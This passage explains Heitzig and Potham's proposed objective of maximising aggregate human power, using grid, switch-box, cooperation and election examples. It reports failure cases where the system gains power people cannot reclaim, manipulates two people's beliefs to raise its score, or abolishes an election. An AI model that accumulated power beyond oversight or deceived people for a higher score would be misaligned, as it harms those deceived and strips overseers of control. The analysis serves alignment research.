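The test used a grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. Every open cell was a possible goal, and the robot did not know which one the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being rewarded separately for any of these steps. The objective can therefore produce useful help even when the robot does not know the person's goal. But because the grid had only one person, aversion to inequality, the feature that matters most for preventing monopoly, had no effect. The 2026 paper contains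 no experiments, though Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger environments.

### Power and beliefs outside the score

The formula counts only people's power, so the AI system's own power can grow without lowering the score. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens a series of boxes containing switches that control parts of the world. If a box has ten switches and people can read the labels on only four, the robot hands over those four and keeps the other six, because handing over switches that nobody can use would only delay opening the next box. The robot soon controls more of the world than people do, and it will use its own switches if it must do so to open the next box.

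Heitzig and Potham reply that it is debatable whether this is a problem if human power grows as well. They may be right as long as the system keeps maximising human power. But if it had learned a different goal in training, it could use the switches for that goal, and people could not take them back. A designer could add a penalty for the system's own power, such as attainable utility preservation, but this would also discourage some useful actions.

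The system may also gain by deceiving people. In one example, two people, each with a single goal, decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When their beliefs are correct, one cooperates and the other doesn't. But if the system convinces each of them that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate. With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, this deception raises P from about −3.3 to about −1.8.

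Both people have false beliefs, yet together they do better by this measure. Heitzig and Potham say that this improvement might justify the manipulation, but they also suggest a penalty for differences between people's beliefs about one another and the system's own predictions. The penalty depends on those predictions being right. They warn more generally that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, which would lead the system to overestimate how much power people have.

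### Which goals and which people

The score also depends on the list of possible goals. In the takeover example, buying bread from one baker and buying it from another were separate goals. If the list included only "has bread", every customer would keep the same power after one baker bought the other. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer can distort the result by listing many variations of some goals and only one of others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes this choice but leaves the designer to decide how finely the model divides the world.

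Another problem is that the formula does not count power that people hold only as a group. In an election between two candidates with a million voters who are equally likely to support either one, a single vote almost never changes the result, so each voter has a capability of about a half for each candidate winning. With ζ at 2, this gives log₂ (¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. If the system cancels the election and appoints one candidate, the capabilities are 1 and 0, which gives 0 bits. Judged by this choice alone, abolishing the election increases everybody's measured power. A system that looked further ahead might keep elections because an unaccountable government could reduce people's power later. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could measure the collective power of groups as well. The voters together could choose either candidate, so as a group they would have 1 bit.

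The designer must also decide whom to include in P. Adding anyone with limited power lowers P, so the birth of a child lowers it too. If three people have 3, 3 and 0 bits, P is about −0.3, and removing the powerless person from the sum raises it to 2. People must therefore stay in the sum after they die, or the deaths of those with the least power would raise P. Heitzig and Potham expect such questions to arise in large populations and compare them with similar problems in theories of welfare.

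How averse to inequality the objective should be is a moral choice that mathematics can't settle. The axioms show which formula follows from a given view, but someone who cares about total power would prefer one person having 10 bits and another having 1 to both having 3. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their requirements may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights. They also call for thorough independent attempts to find faults in the approach. The experiments by Yang and colleagues support the case for counting bystanders, but they did not test this objective.

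### Human power as a constraint

A business could use the measure and keep its own objective. Heitzig and Potham describe a rule that permits an action only if the expected long-term score is at least as high as it would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. A program could then maximise profit among the permitted actions. In the earlier example, the rule would block the purchase of the second supplier however profitable it was, assuming customers' choices didn't recover later.

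The rule can fail when power is already declining for other reasons, because there may be no action that keeps it at its present level. The rule also does not require the program to change the distribution of power that exists when it starts. If one supplier already controls the market, the program may leave that supplier in control, whereas a system that maximised L would try to give customers more choice. But that system would need enough power of its own to change who controls the market.
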